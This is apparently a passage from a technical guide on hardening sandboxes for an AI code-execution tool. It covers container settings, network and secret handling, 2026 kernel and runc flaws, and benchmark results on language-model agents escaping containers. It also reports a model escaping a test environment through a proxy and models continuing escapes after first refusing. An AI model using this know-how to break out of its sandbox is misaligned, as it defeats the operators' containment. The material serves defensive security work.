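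The no-new-privileges setting stops setuid programs from changing the user's identity, so programs such as sudo stop working. It overlaps with the previous setting, but it also prevents a script from taking on root's user ID, which would give it access to files that root owns.

A read-only root file system prevents a script from changing the server's code and so affecting later calls, but it does not protect the running server's memory. Many Python libraries write caches or temporary files, so the command provides 64 megabytes of scratch space at /tmp. Docker keeps this space in memory and discards it when the container stops. The "noexec" flag prevents the kernel from running programs stored there, though Python can still read and run a script from /tmp. The flag may also cause packages that unpack compiled code into /tmp to fail.

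The single read-only mount lets scripts read the sales data without changing it. It should contain only the files the task needs, because a script can read everything in it. A task that produces a new spreadsheet would also need a writable output folder.

Limits on memory, processor time and processes contain a runaway script, but they don't stop one container from reading another's data, as Docker's documentation explains. A large spreadsheet may exceed the memory limit, and the kernel then kills a process in the container. The server shares this limit with its scripts, so a script that uses too much memory can crash the server too. The process limit also counts threads, so a numerical library that starts one thread per processor core can reach it on a machine with many cores.

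An operator can apply most of the same protections in Kubernetes, but even the Restricted policy requires only some of them.

| Protection | Kubernetes setting | Required by the Restricted policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Unprivileged user | `runAsNonRoot: true` | Yes |
| User namespace | `hostUsers: false` | No |
| No capabilities | `capabilities: drop: ["ALL"]` | Yes, but a pod may add NET_BIND_SERVICE |
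| No new privileges | `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` | Yes |
| Read-only root file system | `readOnlyRootFilesystem: true` | No |
| No host folders | No `hostPath` volumes | Yes |
| Memory and processor limits | `resources: limits` | No |
| Process limit | Set for each machine in the cluster | No |
| No service-account token | `automountServiceAccountToken: false` | No |

A pod can therefore satisfy the strictest standard policy while its scripts have access to a token for the cluster. Removing the token stops the scripts from using the pod's identity, but it breaks a server that creates pods itself. As with the Docker socket, the solution is a separate broker that holds the token and creates pods from a fixed template. The pods that run scripts receive no token.

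### Network access

The command above gives the container no network connection. The stdio transport still works because it needs only the standard streams. A server that uses Streamable HTTP needs a network, and its operator must publish a port for clients. Publishing a port with Docker's short form, such as `-p 80:80`, lets other machines connect even if the operator has blocked the port with UFW, a common Linux firewall tool. Adding the address 127.0.0.1 limits connections to the host machine.

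Outgoing connections matter more when a script is hostile. By default, a container can reach the internet and often internal services. On a cloud machine, these may include the address mentioned earlier that returns cloud credentials. The usual restriction is an egress allowlist, which names the destinations a sandbox may contact.

Suppose run_python may contact only a package proxy, an internal service that downloads Python libraries from the internet. A script cannot connect to any other address directly, but the proxy can, and it is a complex program with flaws of its own. A script that can make the proxy fetch an arbitrary address gains the proxy's internet access. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment through such a proxy. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) concludes from this incident that a workload able to take over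 an allowlisted destination can reach everything that destination can.

GitLab recommends four measures:

- Block the parts of the proxy that a client never needs for downloads, such as its administration and token-refresh addresses.
- Limit the proxy's own connections to the package registries that it serves.
- Watch for unusual traffic, such as long connections, bulk transfers out of the network or many requests for packages that do not exist.
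- Secure any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the internet.

Limiting the proxy's own connections is probably the strongest of these measures, provided that a separate firewall enforces the limit. The limit then holds even if an attacker completely controls the proxy. The other measures depend on the proxy's remaining code being sound or on someone noticing the attack in time.

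Data can also leak through a permitted destination that has no flaw. If the list includes a public code-hosting site, a script can upload the sales figures to an attacker's account there. Even a domain name lookup can carry data, because the attacker can put the data in the name and run the server that answers. Podala Narasimha's sample policy for agent pods permits lookups of every name, which leaves this route open. Restricting lookups to the permitted destinations would close most of it.

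The policy needs to identify external services by name because their IP addresses change. Standard Kubernetes network rules work only with addresses, so Podala Narasimha relies on extensions such as Cilium. Cilium's name rules allow traffic to whatever addresses a name currently points to, so unrelated sites that share those addresses may also become reachable.

Podala Narasimha recommends giving the code sandbox no external access in most cases. This is practical for run_python if the image already contains the necessary libraries. The agent application needs a connection to the model, but it runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox doesn't need that connection.

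### Secrets inside the sandbox

If the operator moves the sales figures to a database and gives the run_python server the database password in an environment variable (a named value that a program receives when it starts), the scripts normally inherit the variable because they are child processes of the server. Removing it from the scripts' environment is not enough to hide the password, because Linux generally lets a process read the environment of another process that runs as the same user.

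A hostile script can read or delete every customer's records if the container can reach the database and the account permits it. None of the hardened settings for users, capabilities or files would stop the script, because it stays inside the container and uses a valid password over a permitted connection.

Ordinary agent behaviour can expose secrets too. In *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) observe that MCP tools often have more authority than they need, and warn that an agent may reveal a secret while debugging. They also cite the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can manipulate an agent that has all three into leaking the data. For run_python, the first two are hard to avoid when the user asks about confidential files from outside sources, so cutting off the network is often the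 easiest way to break the combination.

Podala Narasimha's design keeps credentials in separate tool servers, which use them for the agent and never return them. In the example, a sales-query server would hold the database password and return only the requested rows, which the agent application would pass to run_python. A script could not steal the password because the sandbox would never contain it.

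Prompt injection could still cause the model to request the wrong records from the query server. The server therefore needs its own limits, such as a database account that can read only the sales table. When a script does need a credential, the operator can issue one that covers a single task and expires soon afterwards.

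## How do kernel and runtime flaws break a container?

The settings in the hardened run_python command restrict the requests a script can make to the kernel, but the kernel has to enforce them correctly. A script that can trigger certain kernel bugs may escape even if the operator configured the container correctly. The container runtime can fail too, because it has root privileges while setting up the container, and a malicious image can sometimes misdirect it before the restrictions are in place.

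### Why one kernel bug can defeat every namespace

The kernel stores its records of each process's user ID, capabilities and namespaces in its own memory, and no hardware barrier separates one container's records from another's.

The parts of the kernel have no barrier between them either. The code for firewalls, file systems and encryption all runs in the same privileged mode and can write to the same memory, so an error in the firewall code can overwrite a process's user ID. An attacker who controls kernel memory can remove a process's mount namespace, network namespace and capability limits all at once by changing the process's record.

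Attackers use such errors to alter either the kernel's own objects, such as process records, or the contents of files in the page cache.

### Altered kernel objects

Many attacks on kernel objects start from a use-after-free. The kernel reserves memory for small objects and frees it when it no longer needs them. If a programmer overlooks a remaining pointer to a freed object, the kernel may follow that pointer after reusing the memory for something else. An attacker who controls the new contents can make the kernel treat them as the old object, and work from there towards changing the kernel's record of a process.

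CVE-2024-1086, a well-known example, is a flaw in nf_tables, the kernel's packet-filtering code, that lets an attacker make the kernel free the same memory twice. Kernel developers fixed it in early 2024, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, later added it to its list of flaws that attackers exploit. An attacker needs administrative rights over a network namespace to reach the faulty code, but many Linux distributions let ordinary users get these rights by creating their own user namespace.

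A more recent flaw, GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499), requires no such rights. Nebula Security's *IonStack part II* (2026) describes it as a use-after-free that had been in every major Linux distribution since 2011. The company turned the flaw into a container escape that it calls 97% stable, and Google paid the company $92,337 through kernelCTF, which rewards working kernel exploits.

Container settings protect against some of these flaws. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), a benchmark of escape tasks, includes a use-after-free in the kernel's packet sockets that a container can exploit only with the capability CAP_NET_RAW. Docker grants that capability by default, and the hardened run_python command removes it. Neither that command nor removing every capability would have stopped GhostLock, which requires no privilege.

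Attacks on kernel objects often depend on the exact memory layout of a particular kernel version, and a failed attempt can crash the machine. copy.fail, the website of the Copy Fail flaw's discoverers, lists a typical exploit's reliability as 30 to 80% per attempt but cites no data. GhostLock's 97% is far above that range, so operators can't rely on failed attempts to warn them.

### Altered file contents before 2026

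The kernel loads both programs and data from a shared page cache, in blocks called pages. An attacker who can change a cached page therefore changes the file for everyone on the machine, without modifying any process record or knowing any kernel memory addresses. Setuid programs owned by root, such as su, are a common target because code written to their cached copies runs as root.

Dirty COW (CVE-2016-5195), which became public in October 2016, was an early flaw of this kind. Its name refers to copy-on-write. When a process writes to its private view of a read-only file, the kernel is supposed to copy the data first and change only the copy. An attacker could race two operations against each other so that the write reached the original instead. According to Xint's *Copy Fail* (2026), this often took several attempts and sometimes crashed the system.

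*BEACON* (2025), a paper on generating container policies, reproduced the Dirty COW attack and considered its effect on files that a host shares with a container. Operators usually share these files read-only, but a container that exploits Dirty COW can write to them anyway. The exploit used six very common system calls, all allowed by Docker's default seccomp profile.

Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847) followed in March 2022. A pipe is a channel that carries data from one process to another. To save time, the kernel can place a reference to a cached page in a pipe instead of copying the page. The kernel failed to reset a flag when it did this, so data that a process later wrote to the pipe could end up in the cached page. Attackers no longer had to win a race, but the flaw affected only kernels from version 5.8 onwards, which were less than two years old at the time.

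### Copy Fail: four bytes in the wrong place

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), made public on 29 April 2026, is as direct as Dirty Pipe and affects nine years of kernels. The flaw is in AF_ALG, a type of socket that lets ordinary programs ask the kernel to encrypt or decrypt data. Programs normally use sockets to communicate over a network, but an AF_ALG socket connects only to the kernel's cryptographic code.

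A program can pass a file to an AF_ALG socket by reference, so that the kernel works directly on the file's cached pages. This is harmless as long as the kernel only reads them. University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) traces the flaw to a 2017 change in which developers, to improve performance, made the input and output of certain operations share the same memory. This put cached pages that the kernel should only have read into an area it could write to. One algorithm, authencesn, uses its output area as scratch space and writes four bytes past the end of its legitimate output, into the cached file.

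Any unprivileged user can trigger the write on any file they can read, and can choose the position and the four bytes. Repeating the write changes a longer stretch. The kernel never marks the page as changed, so it doesn't save the alteration to disk. The original contents return when the kernel drops the page from memory or the machine restarts.

The advisories seem to disagree about detection. The University of Toronto warns that file-integrity checks still pass, but according to copy.fail, standard checking tools should detect the change. Both can be right, because a scanner that examines a disk snapshot reads the original file, while a tool on the affected machine normally reads through the page cache and gets the altered one, if it runs before the altered page leaves the cache.

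### How the flaw stayed hidden, and how an AI tool found it

Copy Fail arose from three changes that were each reasonable in isolation. According to Xint, authencesn already used its caller's memory as scratch space when developers added it in 2011, but only the kernel's own code for IPsec, a set of protocols for encrypting network traffic, called it then. In 2015, AF_ALG opened this kind of algorithm to ordinary programs and began to accept cached pages. The stray write still reached only the user's own memory, because input and output were separate until the 2017 change joined them.

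The kernel's interface did not prohibit an algorithm from writing past its output. A reviewer of the 2017 change would have needed to know about an undocumented behavior of one algorithm written six years earlier to see the danger. Automated tests that look for crashes were also unlikely to find the flaw, because the kernel keeps running normally after the write. The fix reverts the 2017 change and separates input from output again.

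Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, had studied AF_ALG for an earlier competition and suspected that passing cached pages into cryptographic code might create flaws that few people had looked for. He and his colleagues then used Xint Code, Theori's AI tool for finding security flaws, to examine the kernel's whole cryptographic subsystem. They gave it a few sentences of instructions, including Lee's observation about cached pages. After about an hour, the tool reported Copy Fail as its most severe finding, along with other serious flaws.

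Xint sells the tool, and nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the search. But its account is fairly modest, since Xint credits Lee with the idea that made the search productive. The account supports the claim that AI can quickly search a large body of code for a kind of error that an expert has already described, but it doesn't show that the tool would have found the flaw without Lee's idea.

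### Why a default container was no obstacle

The published exploit is a 732-byte Python script that uses only the standard library. Xint ran the same script on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and SUSE and gained root on each. A run_python server provides nearly everything the attack needs, because it has a Python interpreter and runs untrusted scripts.

The only other requirement was an AF_ALG socket. According to Docker (2026), its default security profiles let containers create one, and the attack needed no capabilities beyond those of a default container. Docker has since changed its defaults to block these sockets, which took two attempts.

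The hardened command from the previous section would not have prevented the write. Running as an unprivileged user and dropping all capabilities make no difference, because the flaw requires neither root nor any capability. The read-only file system stops ordinary writes, but this one bypasses the ordinary write path. Disabling the network leaves AF_ALG available, because AF_ALG sockets carry no network traffic. The no-new-privileges setting would stop an altered su from giving the script root inside the container, but other programs on the host could still read the altered page.

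The read-only folder of spreadsheets is exposed in the same way. A script that can read the sales figures could change them in the cache, and any program on the host that opened the file would read the false numbers. If a user then edited and saved the spreadsheet, the false numbers could reach the disk.

### Why other containers were affected

Containers can share cached pages because the host keeps one copy of each image layer for all the containers that use it. An application's image usually adds a few layers to a common base such as Debian or Python. An overlay file system combines these shared layers with a private, writable layer for each container. When a container changes a file from a shared layer in the ordinary way, the overlay system first makes a private copy.

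Copy Fail skips that step and changes the shared page itself. No namespace gives a container its own page cache, as Im (2026) explains in *Copy Fail*, the second part of Xint's account. A script in one container can therefore alter a Python module that an unrelated container loads, as long as both images include the same Python layer, even if the images have different names. In the example, a script in run_python could change the code of a payment service on the same machine that is built on the same public Python image.

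Side-channel research had already drawn attention to this sharing. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) cites Union Buster, an attack that used overlay file systems to find out which parts of a file another container had recently read. Union Buster only observed the shared cache, whereas Copy Fail can write to it.

The sharing also weakens the protection gained from starting a fresh container for every script. Deleting a container removes its private layer, but an altered page from a shared layer can stay in the host's memory, and the next container from the same image will read it. So preventing further writes isn't enough after a suspected attack. Help Net Security's *Fragnesia* (2026), an article on a related flaw, quotes advice from the Linux vendor CloudLinux to clear the page cache as well, so that the machine reloads its files from disk.

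Whether an attacker can use the cache to take control of the host depends on which cached files the host executes. Im describes two routes. In the first, the attacker takes over a monitoring or storage agent, which often runs in a container with host folders mounted, and alters programs that the host later runs as root. The second route is through runc, which the host runs every time it starts a container. Im used this route to get from an unprivileged container to a root shell on a host in a Kubernetes cluster at Amazon.

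### Exploits before patches

Xint reported the flaw to the Linux kernel's security team on 23 March 2026, and developers added the fix to the main version of the kernel on 1 April. Most machines instead run older kernels from distributions such as Ubuntu and Red Hat, whose staff select and adapt fixes. When Xint published its findings and the exploit four weeks after the fix, many of these kernels still had the flaw.

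copy.fail states that the discoverers waited a month while distributions prepared patches, and that the major ones were available. Other sources contradict this. Docker reports that most distributions had no fix ready. Stanescu (2026), in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, explains that Ubuntu issued an update on the day of disclosure that disabled the faulty module, and followed it later with repaired kernels. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31431 Mitigation for Managed OpenShift (Zero-Reboot BPF LSM DaemonSet)* confirms that every cluster of its OpenShift platform was affected while the fix was still in development.

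Attackers moved faster than normal updates. The University of Toronto's notice of 30 April mentions 91 known exploits and reports of attacks. CISA added Copy Fail to its list of exploited flaws on 1 May, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability Affecting Linux*. During those days, administrators could still protect a machine by disabling the module or blocking AF_ALG sockets, but they had to know about the problem and act before a normal update arrived.

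The distributions were unprepared partly because nobody had told them how serious the flaw was. Brian Pak of Xint said that his company had given the kernel team a working exploit and learned only afterwards that the team doesn't automatically pass such details on (James, 2026, *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*). The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman argued that his team had signalled the flaw's importance by giving Copy Fail a severity score, which it does for few flaws.

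In his reply *CVE-2026-31431*, Solar Designer (2026), the pseudonymous developer who leads the Openwall security project, checked this argument against the team's records. On 25 April, the team had scored 168 flaws. Copy Fail received 7.8 out of 10, and the others between 7.1 and 9.8. Solar Designer seems right that the score was no real warning, since it gave distributions no reason to single out Copy Fail. He asked the team to alert distributions directly, about a week before publication, when it knows that a flaw will attract attention. He also acknowledged that Xint could have contacted the distributions itself, although the kernel team and the distributions' private mailing list have differing rules, which discourages researchers from doing so.

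### Daytona's account of its exposure

The flaw affected Daytona, a company that runs sandboxes for AI-generated code and can host many customers' sandboxes on one machine. According to Daytona's *Security Update* (2026), some of its host machines had already moved to a newer kernel, but on the others a process inside a sandbox could corrupt the page cache. On a shared machine, one customer's sandbox could affect cached files that another customer's sandbox would read.

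Within 12 hours of disclosure, Daytona had patched the remaining machines or disabled the faulty module on them. During that time, it closed its service to new customers so that an attacker could not sign up to use the flaw. It also replaced the credentials stored on the host machines. It found no evidence in its logs that anyone had exploited the flaw, and its own tests did not produce an escape to a host machine.

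Daytona's admission about other customers' sandboxes is the most reliable part of this account, because it runs against the company's interest. The negative findings are less reliable, partly because an altered page leaves no trace on disk and bypasses the ordinary write path, so logs may not record it. Daytona also published its assessment on 30 April, almost three weeks before Im described the route through runc, and did not disclose which attacks it had tried. It uses a different runtime, Sysbox, and it is unclear whether Im's method would work there.

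Daytona adds that customers' stored data was not at risk because the flaw changes only memory. That is true of the flaw itself, but a customer's program that loaded altered code could have changed the stored data through ordinary writes.

### What the later flaws of 2026 add

Lee's work prompted another researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, to look for similar errors. Kim reported Dirty Frag to the kernel team on 30 April, one day after Copy Fail became public. Dirty Frag consists of two flaws in network code, each of which lets an unprivileged user write to the page cache. In both, the kernel decrypts incoming data in place, even though the pages holding the data may belong to a file.

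Kim combined the two flaws because each works on distributions where the other fails, according to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel Dirty Frag LPE Exploit Enables Root Access Across Major Distributions* (2026). The flaw in the IPsec code (CVE-2026-43284) dates from 2017 and requires the attacker to create a namespace, which Ubuntu prevents. The flaw in RxRPC, a protocol that serves a distributed file system (CVE-2026-43500), has no such requirement, but most distributions don't include the module. Ubuntu does, and loads it by default. Either flaw is sufficient by itself (Red Hat, 2026), so the exploit uses whichever one works on the machine. Many reports call the flaws "chained", which wrongly suggests that an attacker needs both.

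The University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag"), and CVE-2026-43500 ("Copy Fail 2"), and CVE-2026-46300* warns that Dirty Frag works even on machines where administrators have already disabled the Copy Fail module as an emergency measure. To block it, they had to disable three more modules, which stopped IPsec connections and the file system that depends on RxRPC from working.

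Patches can also create problems. According to Kim, the fix for one of the Dirty Frag flaws "accidentally activated" Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300), another flaw in the same IPsec code. A researcher at the security company Zellic found Fragnesia with the help of an AI tool. A further variant, DirtyDecrypt, needed its own patch by 18 May. Pedit COW (CVE-2026-46331), a page-cache flaw in the code that manages network traffic, followed in June. *На диске всё чисто, а root уже взяли* (Antipov, 2026) describes it. In October, researchers disclosed another flaw in a path that the Dirty Frag fix had missed.

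| Flaw | Made public in 2026 | State of fixes at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | 29 April | In the main kernel, but missing from most distributions |
| Dirty Frag | 7 May | Incomplete |
| Fragnesia | By 14 May | Available from AlmaLinux and CloudLinux, among others |
| DirtyClone (CVE-2026-43503) | 25 June | Available from Ubuntu since 2 June |
| ZDI-CAN-33367 | 20–21 October | Not yet in the main kernel |

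DirtyClone, a flaw that lets a local user become root, is the only entry in the table that a major distribution is known to have fixed in its kernels well before the flaw was made public. Linuxiac's *Canonical Confirms Ubuntu Fixes for DirtyClone Linux Kernel Flaw* attributes the early fix to a private report to the kernel's maintainers.

Kim had arranged the same kind of secrecy for Dirty Frag until 12 May, but a developer known as Trevor independently found one of the flaws and published it on 7 May. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports that Trevor didn't know about the arrangement and found the flaw, without AI, in a public code change. Anyone can read a fix in an open-source project, so the period between the fix and the distributions' updates is dangerous even when nobody has announced the flaw.

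AI tools may shorten this period of safety further. The engineer Jeremy Stanley told fellow developers that he was tempted to assume others could easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to stop keeping such flaws secret. Greg Dahlman, another developer, thinks the main problem is that these models have made flaws much easier to find without making repairs equally fast. The 2026 record fits Dahlman's view better, since the one case of parallel discovery that iTnews documents involved no AI, while slow or incomplete repairs recur throughout.

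The October flaw was the worst case for defenders because the Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability-buying programme, sent its report and a working exploit to public mailing lists before anyone had merged a fix. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the support company TuxCare used the exploit to become root on several current distributions, including Ubuntu 26.04, which Copy Fail had not affected. The security company Sysdig had seen no attacks by 24 October. It expected that preventing ordinary users from creating user namespaces would block the exploit, but TuxCare had not confirmed this, and the measure would stop rootless containers from working.

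### Flaws during the set-up of a container

An attacker can also exploit a flaw in the runtime, runc, which normally runs as root on the host. To prepare a container, runc opens files, follows links and mounts folders, some of which come from the container's image. If an image can trick runc into using the wrong file, runc performs the harmful action with its own privileges, before the container's restrictions apply. A script that arrives after runc has finished is generally too late to do this, so the risk to run_python depends heavily on each flaw's preconditions.

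CVE-2019-5736, which runc's maintainers disclosed in February 2019, let a container overwrite the runc program on the host. The next time the host started a container, it ran the attacker's program as root. The attacker needed root inside the container. Someone also had to start a hostile image or run a new command in a container the attacker already controlled, because runc enters the container in both cases.

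According to Im, a later change partly reopened this path. The original repair gave each container a temporary copy of runc. Developers later replaced the copy with a read-only view of the host's file, so that all containers could share its cached pages and save memory. A read-only view stops an ordinary write, but Copy Fail can alter the shared pages, and it doesn't require root. Im used this route to reach the Amazon host. It still depends on runc entering the running container, for example when an administrator opens a shell there or an automatic health check runs a command.

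In January 2024, runc's maintainers fixed CVE-2024-21626 in version 1.1.12. Runc had accidentally left a host directory open while it started the container's first process. An attacker who could choose the process's working directory could make it start in that open directory and reach the rest of the host's file system from there. The working directory can be set by the image or by whoever runs a new command in an existing container. A code-running MCP server that let the model choose the working directory and passed that choice to runc could therefore have been attacked this way without a hostile image.

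### The three runc flaws of November 2025

Three flaws that became public together in November 2025 all involve the kernel's /proc directory. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes them as follows:

- CVE-2025-31133 concerns sensitive files in /proc that runc hides by covering them with the harmless device file /dev/null. An attacker who replaces that device file with a link at the right moment can make runc mount a sensitive file as writable instead.
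- CVE-2025-52565 applies the same kind of substitution to the container's console, which runc mounts during set-up.
- CVE-2025-52881 lets an attacker redirect data that runc itself writes to /proc.

OSV's *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm* (2025), which reproduces runc's own advisory, explains that runc writes to /proc to place the container under AppArmor or SELinux. If that write is redirected to a file where it has no effect, the container starts without the protection. AppArmor is one of the few defences against CVE-2025-31133 for most users, so the two flaws are more dangerous together. Other redirected writes can crash the host or change which program the kernel starts when a process crashes. The kernel runs that program as root on the host, outside every container, so an attacker who controls the setting can escape. The escape benchmark mentioned earlier includes a flaw in another runtime, CRI-O,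 that lets an attacker change the same setting.

All three flaws have a severity score of 7.3 and require an attacker who can influence how containers start. The attacker has to supply custom mounts, and for CVE-2025-52881 runc's maintainers describe a second container that shares a mount and changes it while runc is working. An ordinary Dockerfile, which contains the instructions for building an image, can create these conditions. An attacker could therefore exploit an agent that builds images from Dockerfiles in a stranger's code repository, or a server that lets its caller specify mounts. A script sent to the running run_python container doesn't give the attacker this control, because the operator has already fixed the image and the mounts.

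The maintainers fixed the flaws in runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3, but not in the 1.1 series, which they no longer support. If an update has to wait, CNCF recommends running containers as an unprivileged user and using user namespaces that don't map the host's root user into the container. According to the advisory, rootless containers entirely prevent the escalation through redirected writes, because runc then lacks permission to change the dangerous files.

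Other runtimes had similar flaws. The maintainers of crun and youki prepared their own fixes, while LXC is probably safe because it uses the host's /proc instead of the container's. Runc's developers chose the container's /proc to avoid an earlier kind of attack, so copying LXC's design would involve a trade-off.

### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit prepares containers that use an NVIDIA graphics processor. During set-up, the runtime starts the toolkit's helper programs, called hooks, as root on the host machine. In CVE-2025-23266, a hook accepted environment variables from the container's image. One such variable can make a program load additional code when it starts, so a hostile image could run its own code as root on the host.

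NVIDIA rated the flaw 9.0 out of 10 and fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit in July 2025. The score fits cloud services that let customers run their own images on shared GPU machines. A run_python server that uses an image built by its operator is much less exposed, because a script can't change the environment variables of a container that has already started. Giving a container GPU access with Docker's `--gpus` option is far safer than using privileged mode, but the toolkit's hooks then run as root during set-up, and the operator has to keep them up to date along with runc and the kernel.

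## How well can AI agents escape containers?

A dangerous setting or an unpatched kernel is a greater risk if the agent inside the container can find and exploit it unaided. To measure this ability, researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026. Their paper, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, describes 18 tasks in which a model has to break out of a container and read a file outside it. The researchers revised their results later that year because a newer model had already solved every task.

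### A container inside a virtual machine

A successful escape could endanger the researchers' own computers, so each task runs in a Docker container or Kubernetes pod inside a virtual machine. To pass, a model must submit the exact contents of a file on the virtual machine's disk, outside the container. A model that passes is still confined to the virtual machine.

The model can run shell commands, as root in most tasks, and has a network connection but no search tool. The researchers tell it that it is in a container, where the file is, and that it may do anything necessary to get it, but not which weakness to exploit. They built a known weakness into each container and used a reference solution to confirm that the task was solvable.

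Four tasks involve Kubernetes, eight the container runtime and its settings, and six the kernel. Grouping them by cause is more useful for an operator. Eight tasks depend on a dangerous setting, such as privileged mode or a mounted Docker socket, and ten on a published flaw, such as Dirty Pipe or the runc flaw of 2024. A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a specialist would need, from under ten minutes at level 1 to one or two hours at level 5. Two other experts rated the tasks independently, and no two ratings of the same task differed by more than two points.

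### Results with 2.5 million tokens

Each model made five attempts at every task. In the first round, it could read and write up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text, often words or parts of words) per attempt. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. With about 90 runs per model, the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way, so the two were effectively equal.

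Both models escaped in 40% of runs at level 3 and in none at levels 4 and 5. These figures imply that Opus 4.5 escaped in all 30 of its runs at levels 1 and 2, where every task depends on a dangerous container setting.

Many runs cost about $1. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. A failure on a small budget is therefore weak evidence that a container is safe, since an attacker can pay for a longer attempt or try again.

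GPT-5.2 scored only 27%, although it is newer than GPT-5. The researchers suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Refusals probably explain much of the difference. GPT-5.2 used refusal-like language in about 46% of its runs, and it stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failures. Its score therefore reflects its willingness as well as its ability. Refusals do not reliably prevent escapes, because models often went on to complete the task after initially refusing.

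The researchers also told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which weakness to look for. With budgets below 100,000 tokens, the hints helped both models considerably, which suggests that finding the weakness was the main obstacle early in a run. With larger budgets, the hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. An attacker who knows a machine's weakness could give a model the same hints.

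During the benchmark's development, models found four unintended escape routes. Two led over the network into the virtual machine, whose software still had default login details. In one of these, the model had memorized where to find a publicly known login key. The other two exploited a different flaw in the same outdated kernel. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* takes these routes as a sign of how easily gaps appear even when security-conscious teams design the containers. Disabling the network, as the hardened run_python command does, would have closed the two network routes.

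### Mythos Preview and the larger budget

For the revision, the researchers tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the earlier limit. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* compares this 100% with 56% for Opus 4.5, released less than five months earlier. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the 100% is the share of tasks Mythos Preview solved at least once, while the 56% is the share of runs in which Opus 4.5 succeeded. Mythos Preview succeeded in 76 of its 90 runs, or 84%.

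The 56% also conflicts with the 49% given for Opus 4.5 elsewhere in the paper, which does not explain the difference. Errors interrupted 13 of the model's runs. Excluding those runs would raise the 49% to about 57%, so the difference may come from how they were counted.

| Model | Token limit per run | Runs that escaped | Failures with a crashed sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% | None reported |
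| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% | None reported |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% (also given as 56%) | None reported |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% | None reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% | 15 of 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% | 20 of 31 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 67% | 19 of 30 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% | 14 of 14 |

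The success rates in the last four rows are calculated from the number of failures in 90 runs. These four models had the same budget, so the budget can't explain why Mythos Preview did better than the other three. Its lead over Opus 4.5 is harder to interpret because the researchers did not rerun Opus 4.5 with the larger budget, so nobody knows how much extra tokens alone would have improved its success rate. The paper does plot success against tokens used, which allows a comparison of all the models at 2.5 million tokens.

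All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures ended with an unresponsive sandbox. Such crashes typically happened early in a run, after an exploit had damaged the container, the runtime or the virtual machine's kernel, and left the model without a working environment for the rest of its token budget. On the harder tasks, success stopped rising as the budget grew, but the researchers attribute this largely to crashes and do not conclude that the models had reached the limit of their ability.

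The benchmark counts a crash as a failure because it ends the agent's access and would attract attention in a real deployment. This is sensible for measuring escapes, but if a script in run_python crashes the host's kernel, every other container on that machine stops too.

Mythos Preview's result leaves the public tasks with little room to measure stronger models, but AISI keeps a private set for its own tests. More capable models have since appeared. According to News Anyway's *AI Model Containment Failures Expose Cracks in Frontier Safety Testing* (2026), OpenAI's Astra is the first of its models to exceed the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. One way to meet that threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help.

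### Patched and monitored systems

SandboxEscapeBench measures how often models escape from containers with known weaknesses, not from well-maintained ones. Its ten published flaws are all old enough for fixes to be available, and the most recent dates from 2024. The other tasks rely on dangerous settings that the hardened run_python command avoids. On an up-to-date host, the command's container would have none of the benchmark's 18 weaknesses, so neither the 50% nor the 84% applies to it.

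The results do show the danger of patching slowly. A flaw can become public before most machines have a fix, as Copy Fail did. A model that can adapt a known exploit for about a dollar makes that delay more dangerous, because attackers need less skill and time to use the flaw.

The benchmark also has no intrusion detection, and the agents do not have to hide or hurry. At least one kernel task runs without seccomp, so success there does not show that an agent could get past Docker's default profile. However, the benchmark may understate what a well-equipped attacker could do, because its agents have no web search, long-term memory or specialised tools. The instructions explicitly ask agents to escape, so the scores do not measure how often an agent would try to during ordinary work.

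Two other benchmarks test how well agents exploit software flaws, which is only one part of a container escape. *ExploitGym* (2026) contains 898 tasks based on real flaws, including 193 in the Linux kernel. In each task, an agent must turn an input that triggers a flaw into a working exploit. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) uses 20 Linux and 20 Windows flaws to test whether an agent can achieve particular effects, such as writing a chosen value to a chosen address in kernel memory.

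### Attempts against virtual machines

Some newer tests ask agents to escape from a virtual machine. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits asked GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape from one on his Linux computer. The virtual machine used QEMU, a common program for running virtual machines, and KVM, the kernel component that supports them.

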